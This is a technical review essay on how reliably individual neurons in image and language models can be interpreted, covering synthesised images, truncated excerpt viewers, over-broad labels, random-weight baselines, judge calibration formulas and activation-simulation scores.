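The result from Geirhos and colleagues is a good reason to distrust the details of a synthesised image, including the whiskers and fur that made 4e:55 look like a cat detector. But their conclusion that such images don't explain how the network processes photographs goes a little too far. A synthesised cat lacks the background and lighting of a photograph, so many units could respond differently even if the image contained exactly the parts that matter for "cat".

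Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum guarantees almost nothing about its values elsewhere. For neural networks in general, it doesn't even guarantee that one can tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable, but it applies to text as well as images. If an agent writes a passage that activates a neuron more than anything in a corpus, as Tigges and colleagues' agents have done, the passage may reveal what the neuron does in extreme cases but not in ordinary ones.

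Synthesised images still help people predict what excites a unit, but photographs help more. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs excited it strongly. With synthesised references, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs as references, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. The two experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, but the second confirmed the main result of the first.

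The task favours photographs in one respect. A participant who saw nine of the clock photographs that excited the curve detector 3b:379 would correctly pick a tenth without realising that the neuron responds to the curve of the rim. A synthesised image would show curves and no clock, which is less helpful for picking the photograph but closer to what the neuron detects. A high score therefore means that people can predict which similar photographs will excite a unit, but they may have the wrong explanation for why.

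Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining them with dataset examples. They add that this combination can fail too, because someone with access to the network can also manipulate which natural examples activate a neuron most strongly.

### What the viewer cuts off

Cammarata's Titanic neuron was misleading for a simpler reason. A language model predicts what comes next, and a neuron may be helping with that prediction, so the text after the token where it fires can help show what it does. A viewer might leave that text out because the model reads from left to right, so a neuron's activation at one token can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

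A viewer that cuts off the text where a neuron fires can make related examples look unrelated. Suppose a neuron fires at the end of "the crew lowered the last", "he inherited a small fishing" and "we are all in the same". These fragments seem to be about an emergency, an inheritance and solidarity, but the next word in all three is "boat". Cammarata's tool cut the text off in this way, which made the Titanic neuron look incoherent. He says that when a neuron appears to do unrelated jobs, there is almost always this kind of explanation, though he gives no count.

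An inspector needs to see the text on both sides of the token on which a neuron fires. The viewer in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) displays the five tokens after it, though the paper notes that they can't have influenced the neuron. But whoever wrote the document chose the next word, and the model may have predicted a different one. A neuron that fires on "fishing" may promote "boat" even where the text reads "he inherited a small fishing village", and the example will then look like a mistake. A better viewer would also list the model's most likely next words and the words that the neuron's output vector promotes. The opposite error is possible too. "Boat" often follows "fishing", so a neuron that only detects fishing can look as if it predicts boats. Switching the neuron off and checking whether "boat" becomes less likely can distinguish between these two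 kinds of neuron.

An excerpt can also start too late to include what made the neuron fire. For example, the database of neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses excerpts of at most 95 tokens. If a neuron responds to a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) thousands of tokens earlier, every excerpt will leave it out. Longer excerpts would include the prompt, but the inspector would then have to search much more text for what the examples share. It is often easier to take one example and delete earlier passages until the neuron stops firing.

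A viewer that sorts only by the highest activations hides the negative pole, which is where the "John" neuron adds "John". Showing both poles fixes this, but in a gated neuron each pole can have two causes. A positive activation usually means that the gate is open and w_up · x is positive, but it can also occur when the gate is shut and w_up · x is negative. For example, if w_gate · x is −1.3, the gate's value is −0.28, and a w_up · x of −10 gives an activation of +2.8. An inspector who sees only the activation will mix the two cases and may mistake the mixture for polysemanticity. A viewer that also showed the gate's value and w_up · x would let the inspector separate the examples by cause before interpreting them.

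### Text that is rare or missing

The remedies so far depend on the data containing the important examples and on an inspector reading enough of them. Foote describes a GPT-2 neuron for which these conditions were barely met. Examples of its main behaviour outnumbered those of a second one by nearly 50 to 1. An inspector who reads 20 examples drawn at random from such a mixture has a 67% chance of seeing only the main behaviour, and would need to read about 150 to reduce the chance to 5%.

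Foote's remedy is to have a program sort the examples. For each one, the program multiplies every number that enters the neuron by its input weight. The sum of these products determines the activation, so the list of products shows which parts of the input made the neuron fire. The program then groups examples with similar lists, and the inspector reads a few from each group. This can reveal a rare behaviour, but only if the collection contains it. Foote kept at most 100 strong examples per neuron, so a ratio of nearly 50 to 1 means that the rare behaviour appeared in about two of them, which is enough to suggest a second function but not to establish it.

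Dangerous behaviour may be too rare for an inspector to notice. A neuron might fire strongly on a million tokens about chess and on 100 tokens in which someone tricks the model into helping with a crime. "Chess" would correctly describe 99.99% of these firings, and an inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 100 exceptions. The neuron would count as readable by any overall measure, even though the description leaves out what a safety researcher most wants to know.

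In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) argued that findings like those of Tigges and colleagues, published four days earlier, depend heavily on the choice of texts. Researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things, often in situations that nobody has tested. An explanation that works on familiar documents may be of little use there. testingthewaters suggests that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt. A neuron labelled "chess" adds little on an article about chess openings, but a neuron that correctly signalled a harmful request hidden in an innocent-looking one would add a lot.

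testingthewaters proposes five kinds of text for testing whether the methods generalise:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as a list of observations from a randomly generated process;
- gibberish;
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts, constitutions and other texts that receive special emphasis in training;
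- jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and other malicious prompts.

The post reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that neurons are harder to read on these texts. It also says that at least some of Goodfire's results probably carry over to other models. The five tests differ in importance. If neurons make no sense on gibberish, that may be because the model isn't doing anything sensible with it. Failure on jailbreaks would be much more serious, because people use them on purpose and the model's response can be coherent and harmful.

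A researcher who suspects a particular danger can collect texts that provoke it and look for the neurons that fire. That works for known jailbreaks but not for behaviour that nobody has thought of. Agents that write their own test texts don't need a corpus to contain the right passage, but they also usually start from a guess about what the neuron does. Automatic synthesis doesn't need a guess, but in language models it has to search among discrete tokens and can produce strings that no user would type.

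## How far can the inspector's judgement be trusted?

Even with a fair sample of a neuron's firings, a person or a model can misjudge whether they have one thing in common, and more examples won't remove these errors. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job depends on many such judgements, so it matters how often the same judges would have found "one main job" in something meaningless.

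### Labels that stretch

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had a language model describe features that sparse autoencoders had learned. One feature came from a transformer whose layers had random weights, so they had never learned anything about people or places. It fired on the letters "lat" in the web address of the Los Angeles Times, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. The language model described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", and also mentioned places, people, organisations, time and concepts. This description fits all three examples, but it is so broad that it also fits most of the English language.

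A human inspector would be unlikely to start with a label as broad as "instructions", but could reach it in small steps. Suppose a neuron fires on chess and poker, and the inspector labels it "games". The inspector then finds that it also fires on tax law and changes the label to "systems of rules", then changes it to "instructions" after seeing it fire on a few recipes. Each change seems reasonable, and each label still gives the neuron a single function. But the inspector should have counted tax law as evidence against a single function instead of changing the label to fit.

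The reading of 4e:55 as a V detector can be tested, even though "V shape" is also a broader label than "cat" or "car". A test with rounded-off cat faces could prove that reading wrong, whereas almost nothing could count against "instructions".

The inspector also cannot look up what counts as a single concept. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) points out that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions. Wittgenstein's example was "game". Chess, patience and throwing a ball at a wall are all games, but it is hard to find anything that all games share and nothing else does. The paper therefore measures what people judge to be interpretable instead of relying on a definition. This is sensible, but the result then depends on the standard those people apply.

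A written rule can at least limit how broad a label becomes. It should set two minimums, one for the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label, and one for the share of cases matching the label in which the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, mostly on the names of ships. "Proper noun" fits 95% of its firings, but if one token in ten belongs to a proper noun, the neuron doesn't fire on 99.9% of them. "Name of a ship" might fit only 85% of the firings, but the neuron fires on half of all ship names. Under the first minimum alone, "proper noun" would score higher even though it is the worse label.

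The rule also has to specify whether it counts poles or neurons, how weak an activation can be and still count, and whether a label may contain the word "or". It has to define a job as either what makes the neuron fire or what the neuron adds, because the number of jobs the "John" neuron has depends on that definition. It also has to limit how much an offshoot may differ from the main pattern, as "do it yourself" differs from "iy". An inspector who makes these choices afterwards, neuron by neuron, will tend to choose whatever makes each neuron look neater.

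Cammarata's preference for judging each neuron by its own standard suits exploration, and Méloux and colleagues explicitly exempt exploratory work from the statistical checks they recommend. But the 90% figure is a count, so every neuron counted has to be judged by the same standard.

### Which neurons readers get to see

Most readers see only the neurons that a researcher chose to show them. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe one that fires on numbers only when they count people, and another that fires on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. They acknowledge that they selected these examples and did not try to be systematic. Researchers selected the Titanic neuron and the "John" neuron in much the same way.

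Memorable examples are easy to find in a large model. If only one in a thousand of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles had a single clear function, a researcher would still have 3,300 to choose from. A collection of clear examples therefore proves that such neurons exist but is almost no evidence of how common they are.

Random sampling fixes this, but the researcher still has to say which population the percentage describes. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, because image models tend to have more units in later layers. Suppose an early layer has 100 units, 90% of them readable, and a late layer has 900, 50% of them readable. Drawing the layer first gives an expected readable share of 70%, while drawing from all 1,000 units gives 54%. In a transformer whose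 layers all have the same width, both methods give the same expected share.

### Three raters or 1,900

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a different activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), makes neurons easier to read. SoLU lets the strongest neurons in a layer suppress the others, so activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 2, 0, 2 and 0. The researchers trained ordinary and SoLU transformers in five sizes, from one layer to 64, and drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models. Another 60 came from a control model, for a total of 660.

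Some of the paper's authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, they spent one to two minutes looking at about 20 excerpts on which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They didn't know which model a neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. In the largest pair of models, the figures were 33% and 42%, too small a difference to be conclusive with 60 neurons from each model.

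Hiding the model's identity protects a comparison between models, since a generous rater will usually pass more neurons of both kinds, which leaves much of the gap in place. The percentages themselves still depend on the rater. One of the three raters passed about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two passed about 40%, although all three were colleagues applying the same written rule. They later discussed the difference and concluded that the strict rater had been less willing to ignore weak activations. Cammarata's 90% is also a percentage rather than a comparison, so a different rater could change it a good deal.

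Another limitation is that the excerpts showed raters where a neuron fired, but only by chance included cases where the supposed pattern was present and the neuron did not fire. Elhage and colleagues found three neurons that fire on the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. The label "the word *die*" would fit every top example of all three, but it would be wrong for each because it leaves out the language.

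Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron that looks clean when it fires strongly may not be clean in general. SoLU makes this worse because their models needed an extra step that rescales each layer's output, and they suspect this step lets the layer pass on features that are spread over many weakly active neurons. The raters could have been right about everything they saw and still have missed a large part of what the layer was doing.

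Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the expert raters with more than 1,900 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tested 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, about 30 people did Borowski and colleagues' task, using nine images that strongly excite the unit and nine that weakly excite it to judge which of two new images excites it more. The researchers used practice trials and a few questions with obvious answers to catch careless participants. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the checks.

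With photographs as reference images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better on larger models or on models trained on 400 million images instead of one million, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). For two of the models, the researchers also tried a harder version of the task, in which the new images came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised reference images it fell almost to chance.

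These results don't necessarily contradict Cammarata, who reports that newer design changes made InceptionV1's last layer almost entirely readable, because the two studies measure different things. Participants in the experiment never had to name what a unit responds to, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars could score very well. Its reference images would show cats and cars, and people would pick the new image with a cat in it. The experiment therefore avoids labels that can be stretched to fit, but it doesn't measure whether a unit responds to only one kind of thing.

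It also sets a low bar. If people either know the answer or guess, 80% correct means that they knew it in 60% of trials, because (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This calculation assumes that guessing is the right comparison. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in BERT's units, so people might also score above 50% for a random direction. If they scored 75%, we would learn little about the units from a score of 80%.

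### Cases with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. The standard analysis, which tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to track the emotional content. The same thing can happen with a language model's neurons. If none of the 12,288 neurons in a layer of Qwen3-8B had anything to do with sentiment, a test at the usual 5% level would still pick out about 614 of them.

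Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They produced one using a version of BERT with random weights. With 300 sentences from film reviews, they found directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. They call this the easy case, because the correlations shouldn't remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. It is harder to spot a result that is much better than chance but no better than a random network would give.

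Heap and colleagues found something close to this. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input);
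- the model as it was before training;
- a control in which a token received a new random embedding every time it occurred, so that nothing tied a word to its activations.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each feature, then used it to identify which marked tokens in a set of texts had really made the feature fire. On the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively poorly. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones.

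The judge's scores for the random networks were accurate. Many features from these networks fired on a single word, such as "papers" or "tasks", and a description that named the word was correct. But even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, which an autoencoder can pick up, so an accurate description was not evidence that the network had learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

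The overlap itself doesn't carry over to neurons. An autoencoder searches for sparse directions and may find them even in a random network, whereas nobody has fitted that network's neurons to anything. But an inspector who reads only the top examples could still be misled in a similar way. In the first layer of a random transformer, a neuron's activation may depend almost entirely on the current token. Some token will happen to give the highest value, and if it occurs often enough, it will fill the whole list. The inspector would see "papers" twenty times and record that the neuron responds to one thing. Examples with weaker activations would include unrelated words and reveal the mistake. Cammarata's figure of 97% for neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures considers only strong activations, so this comparison is more important for it than for most results.

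Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether training made the neurons readable. Researchers also compare neurons with random combinations of neurons from the same trained network to test whether neurons are more readable than other directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which the neurons of image models seemed no easier to interpret than such combinations.

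*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* made the comparison with automated scores. It included principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Roughly the first 30 of 2,048 were highly interpretable, and the rest did no better than neurons. Learned features did better than neurons and random directions. They had an unfair advantage, because a cut-off removed their weak activations and so reduced noise, but they still did better without it.

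The cut-off matters for neurons too. A gated neuron's activation is close to zero when its gate is shut. A random combination of neurons has no gate, and that alone will make it look noisier. A fairer comparison would be to show the inspector the top examples for a random gated neuron, built by replacing w_gate and w_up with random numbers of a realistic size.

Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their work on the computational roles of neurons. These are the right sort of comparison for testing the claim that neurons are natural units of a network. But we can't use them to estimate how often the judges in Cammarata's separate audit would have approved a meaningless case, because that depends on those judges and the rule they used.

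A comparison case can also show why neurons look selective. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. inneratom-ai found that these neurons look unusually selective, firing most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens they are sent. In two models, sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router's choices depend much less on which token it is handling.

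### Correcting for a generous judge

Once we know how often a judge approves meaningless cases, we can correct the judge's result. Let t be the true share of neurons with one main job. Suppose the judge recognises all of these, and also finds "one main job" in a share f of the others. The judge will then approve a share

p = t + (1 − t) × f

and solving for t gives

t = (p − f)/(1 − f)

The two-image task used the same correction, with f = 0.5 for guessing. For an audit that approves 90% of neurons, it gives:

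| Share of meaningless cases approved (f) | Corrected share of neurons with one main job |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% |

These values of f are illustrative, because Cammarata's estimate comes without one. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, f depended heavily on the choice of meaningless case. Annotators found a pattern in 14% of sets of random sentences but in 82% of sets from random directions. With p = 0.9, f = 0.14 gives a corrected estimate of 88%, and f = 0.82 gives 44%. But the annotators were asked only whether they saw a pattern, which is an easier test to meet than "one main job", so neither rate should be applied to Cammarata's audit.

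The formula also makes assumptions that could leave the corrected share too low or too high. It assumes that the judge recognises every neuron with one job. If the judge recognises only 95% of them and f is 0.6, the denominator becomes 0.95 − 0.6, and the corrected share rises from 75% to 86%. The formula also assumes that the judge wrongly approves neurons with several jobs exactly as often as the meaningless cases. The judge would probably approve a neuron with one dominant job and a rare second one more often, which would make the corrected share too high. Random directions in a trained network may pick up some real structure, in which case approving them isn't always an error and the corrected share is too low.

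A high f also makes the result very imprecise. If the judge examines 500 poles and 200 meaningless cases, the corrected 75% at f = 0.6 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, while the corrected 50% at f = 0.8 has a margin of about 19. Tightening the rule until the judge rejects most meaningless cases is better than relying on the correction afterwards.

### A protocol for an audit

An audit of a model such as Qwen3-32B could go as follows.

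1. **Draw the sample at random.** The researchers pick 500 poles from all layers and publish the list before anyone looks at them. Poles that defeat the judges stay in the count.

2. **Fix the rule in writing.** It states the unit, the activation range, the two minimums for a label, and how to treat offshoots and labels with "or". The researchers try it out on other neurons first, since a rule that nobody has tried will need changing halfway through.

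3. **Mix in about 200 cases with known answers.** Some are random gated neurons in the trained model, and some are neurons from a copy with random weights. Others combine the examples of two clearly readable neurons with unrelated jobs, which imitates a polysemantic neuron much better than random numbers do. A few neurons that researchers have built by hand to do one job show how often the judges miss a real one. All cases have the same number of excerpts and the same highlighting, so that their appearance doesn't give them away.

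4. **Use at least three judges who have no stake in the result.** They work separately and don't know which cases are real. A model can be a judge if it faces the same test cases. It is also cheap enough to repeat the audit on 20 randomised copies of the network. As Méloux and colleagues explain, if the trained network beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

5. **Report agreement beyond chance.** Two judges who each approve 90% of poles at random will agree on 82% of them, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 85%, they have closed only a sixth of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

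6. **Publish everything.** This means the raw share, the approval rate for each kind of test case, the corrected share with its margin of error, and the label and examples for every pole. Where two labels fit equally well, as "cat or car" and "V shape" once did for 4e:55, Méloux and colleagues' advice is to report both. Test cases can show that a label is better than nothing, but they can't choose between two good ones.

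Choi and colleagues' annotator took 3.6 minutes per case. At that speed, three judges would need about 126 hours in total to each read all 700 cases. Checking the labels against new texts and running ablations would take longer.

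## Can a description predict what the neuron will do?

Judges who approve a label have already seen where the neuron fires, so they can stretch the label to fit. In a stricter test, a judge who has never seen the neuron reads the description and some new text, then predicts where the neuron will fire. The tester compares these predictions with the real activations. This test doesn't require a list of features. The label "instructions", which was stretched to cover both chess and recipes, should do badly because a judge relying on it would predict firings in far too many places. But vague descriptions have often done well because testers chose texts on which vagueness barely lowers the score.

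### Simulating activations

The best-known version is the one OpenAI used on GPT-2 in 2023, with a scoring method that William Saunders devised. GPT-4 first described a neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, then read the description and an excerpt and predicted the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The method averaged the simulator's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, so an even split between 8 and 10 counted as 9.

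The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s, over all the tokens in the test:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means that the simulated values rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and a score near 0 means that they are no help. Suppose the description is "deadlines" and the text is "Essays are due on Friday":

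| | Essays | are | due | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator missed "Friday" but still scores 0.79. It would get the same score if it predicted 5 for "due" instead of 10, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a second score, which they consider the gold standard. The researchers ran GPT-2 with simulated activations in place of the neuron's real ones and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the neuron's activation with its average:

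ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average)

If replacing the neuron's activations with their average changes the probabilities by 0.010, and replacing them with the simulated activations changes the probabilities by only 0.004, the score is 0.6. Scoring every neuron this way would have taken too much compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

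The average correlation was only about 0.15. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8, but OpenAI found most of these uninteresting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people, which partly explains the low scores.

OpenAI also searched one layer for mixtures of neurons that the simulator could predict well. These mixtures scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The search adjusted only the mixtures to raise their scores, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that neurons are the wrong units.

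### High scores for wrong descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, because a score that high looks reliable. For each description, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fitted the description.

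The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions (precision), but only 50% of the phrases that made them fire fitted the descriptions (recall). One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired on a mention of Wednesday but not on a mention of Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions were too inaccurate to rely on safely, though they carried some information. Neurons paired with their own descriptions scored 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while randomly paired neurons and descriptions scored zero.

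Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing. That threshold is strict for recall, because OpenAI claimed only that these descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. Even though it is lenient for precision, 36% of the phrases that should have excited the neuron failed to produce a positive activation.

Such descriptions could score 0.8 because OpenAI's test used only ten excerpts per neuron, five from the top of the ranking and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but the test can expose the error only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random excerpts will, and the description will probably get a perfect score.

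Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same weakness in many other scores. They took the correct labels for a unit, added an equal number of wrong ones at random, and checked whether the score fell. For a neuron that fires on one input in 1,000, the effect is as follows:

| Score over all inputs | Exact description | Description twice as broad |
|---|---|---|
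| Accuracy | 100% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 100% | 99.95% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on inputs that make the neuron fire and on those that don't. It hardly changes here because the extra errors are spread over the 999 inputs that don't make the neuron fire. On real units, correlation over ordinary data fell in 99.9% of cases, but correlation over a mixture of top and random examples fell in only 60%. Asking people whether a description fits the top examples is no better, because it measures only recall, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out.

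Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that the model uses. They explain the method with a hypothetical model that completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher runs the model on this prompt but gives the chosen neurons the activations they have when the prompt says 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should become 2001. Their tasks for GPT-2 included converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the right words had far more effect, so the layer contained useful neurons that the descriptions failed to identify.

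Even then, the researchers had to intervene on hundreds of neurons to change the answer, and they never found a task where one neuron was enough. This is weak evidence that single neurons don't matter, because a neuron can contribute to an answer that many others also support.

### Newer descriptions

By 2024, machine-written descriptions had scored higher than human ones on this kind of test. Choi and colleagues tested theirs on 100 random neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using mostly top examples and a few random excerpts. Their descriptions averaged a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. One of the researchers, chosen as the best scorer of four, wrote the human descriptions and could see the simulator's score and revise each description to raise it.

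The simulator may have favoured the machine's descriptions, because Choi and colleagues had trained it on machine-written ones. They warn that it could have learned links between wording and activations that no person would recognise. When they used a larger Llama model without this training as the simulator, the machine's descriptions still scored higher, but the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The machine's lead therefore looks real, though smaller. The score for the same descriptions of the same neurons fell from 0.61 to 0.38, so scores depend heavily on the simulator. Comparing 0.61 with OpenAI's 0.15 is even less meaningful, because the model, the excerpts and the simulator all differ.

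The score is more useful for choosing between descriptions of the same neuron. For the neuron that fires on "stab" and "LAB", the description that listed word fragments scored 0.86, and the one about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01.

The strongest results so far are from Tigges and colleagues, who studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A judge model received the descriptions that their research agents had written. The researchers report three results:

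- **Detection:** the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** the judge predicted strong activations token by token, well enough to repair 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- **Synthesis:** text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

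The 73% is similar to OpenAI's ablation score, and it is more informative than a correlation because it depends on what the model does with the simulated values. But it is a share of only the damage that a perfect simulation could repair. If that were 80% of the total, for example, the simulated activations would repair 58% of the total. The result also covers only strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

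### One firing in a thousand passages

The 95% for detection sounds nearly perfect, but its meaning depends on how rare firings are. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the results would be:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
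| Judge predicts a firing | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 (1.9%) of the 5,090 passages that the judge flags contain a real firing. Always predicting "no firing" would be right 99.9% of the time on the same text but would never find a firing.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors the judge makes. Suppose half the test passages contain firings. One judge finds 90% of them and raises no false alarms, while another finds all of them but also flags 10% of the other passages. Both are 95% accurate. On the 100,000 passages above, all the passages flagged by the first judge would contain real firings, compared with 1% of those flagged by the second. Testers should therefore report the rates of missed firings and false alarms separately.

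The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flagged passages to be real firings. A small test can't establish a rate that low, because even if the judge raised no false alarms, the tester would need about 3,000 random passages to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

How much this matters depends on what the description is used for. Someone who can run the model can read the activation directly, so they don't need a judge to flag passages. They want to know what the text contains when the neuron fires, and the base rate isn't a problem for that. In the example, the judge recognises 95% of real firings from the description, however rare they are. But a very broad description would do equally well on those firings while telling the reader almost nothing, so the false alarms are needed to distinguish a precise description from a broad one.

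### Passages that would make the test harder

Random text rarely contains anything close to what a neuron detects. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Against random text, both would score well on passages without a firing, since few of those passages contain "stop" at all. These control passages would be harder:

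- the same word in other settings, such as "bus stop" or "please stop";
- the same meaning in other words, such as "don't quit";
- passages that strongly excite a neuron with a similar description but not this one;
- passages on which the neuron fires weakly;
- the same kinds of passage from novels, computer code and other languages.

A program can find many such passages by taking passages on which the neuron fires, searching a corpus for the most similar ones, and keeping those on which the neuron does not fire. For the neuron that Huang and colleagues tested on days of the week, this search should find sentences about Thursdays.

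A judge's accuracy will be lower on near misses than on random text, and how much lower depends on how close the tester makes them. Accuracy on near misses therefore can't replace the false-alarm rate on ordinary text, which measures how often the description misleads, but testing near misses shows where the description goes wrong. Tigges and colleagues measured their 95% against random text, so it shows that a judge can recognise the general kind of text a neuron responds to, but not that the description has the right boundaries.

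The control passages also have to look like the ones where the neuron fires. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing, a test in which the judge sees highlighted tokens and decides whether they match the description. The study used test runs stored by Neuronpedia for features from a sparse autoencoder. The software had highlighted an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the feature fired and 3.6 in the others. A rule that only counted highlights, and was given the number used in passages where the feature didn't fire, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

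When Chen made the highlights uninformative, the rule fell to chance, while one of the original judges scored almost exactly as before, so the language models weren't necessarily relying on the highlights. But a high score alone is poor evidence that the description is good when a rule that never reads the description can beat the judge.

Chen found a related problem in OpenAI's neuron data. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation for every token in it would have given a correlation of 0.288. The comparison isn't fair, because GPT-4 didn't have those averages, but it shows that a simulator could match GPT-4's score by recognising which excerpts activate a neuron, without knowing which words are responsible.

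The best control is to give the judge the wrong description. Chen had a commercial model called Jev simulate the same 400 neurons. It scored 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with descriptions shuffled between neurons, so even the poor descriptions of 2023 contained information about their neurons. A harder test would swap the descriptions of two similar neurons, such as two that respond to different board games. If the score barely changed, the descriptions would capture the topic but not what distinguishes the neurons.

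### Text written to order

A tester can also have a language model use the description to write text that should make the neuron fire. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early version of this method called SASC ("Summarize and Score"). Its score is how much more strongly the unit responds to that text than to ordinary text, measured in standard deviations. On artificial units with known answers, SASC found the right description 88% of the time.

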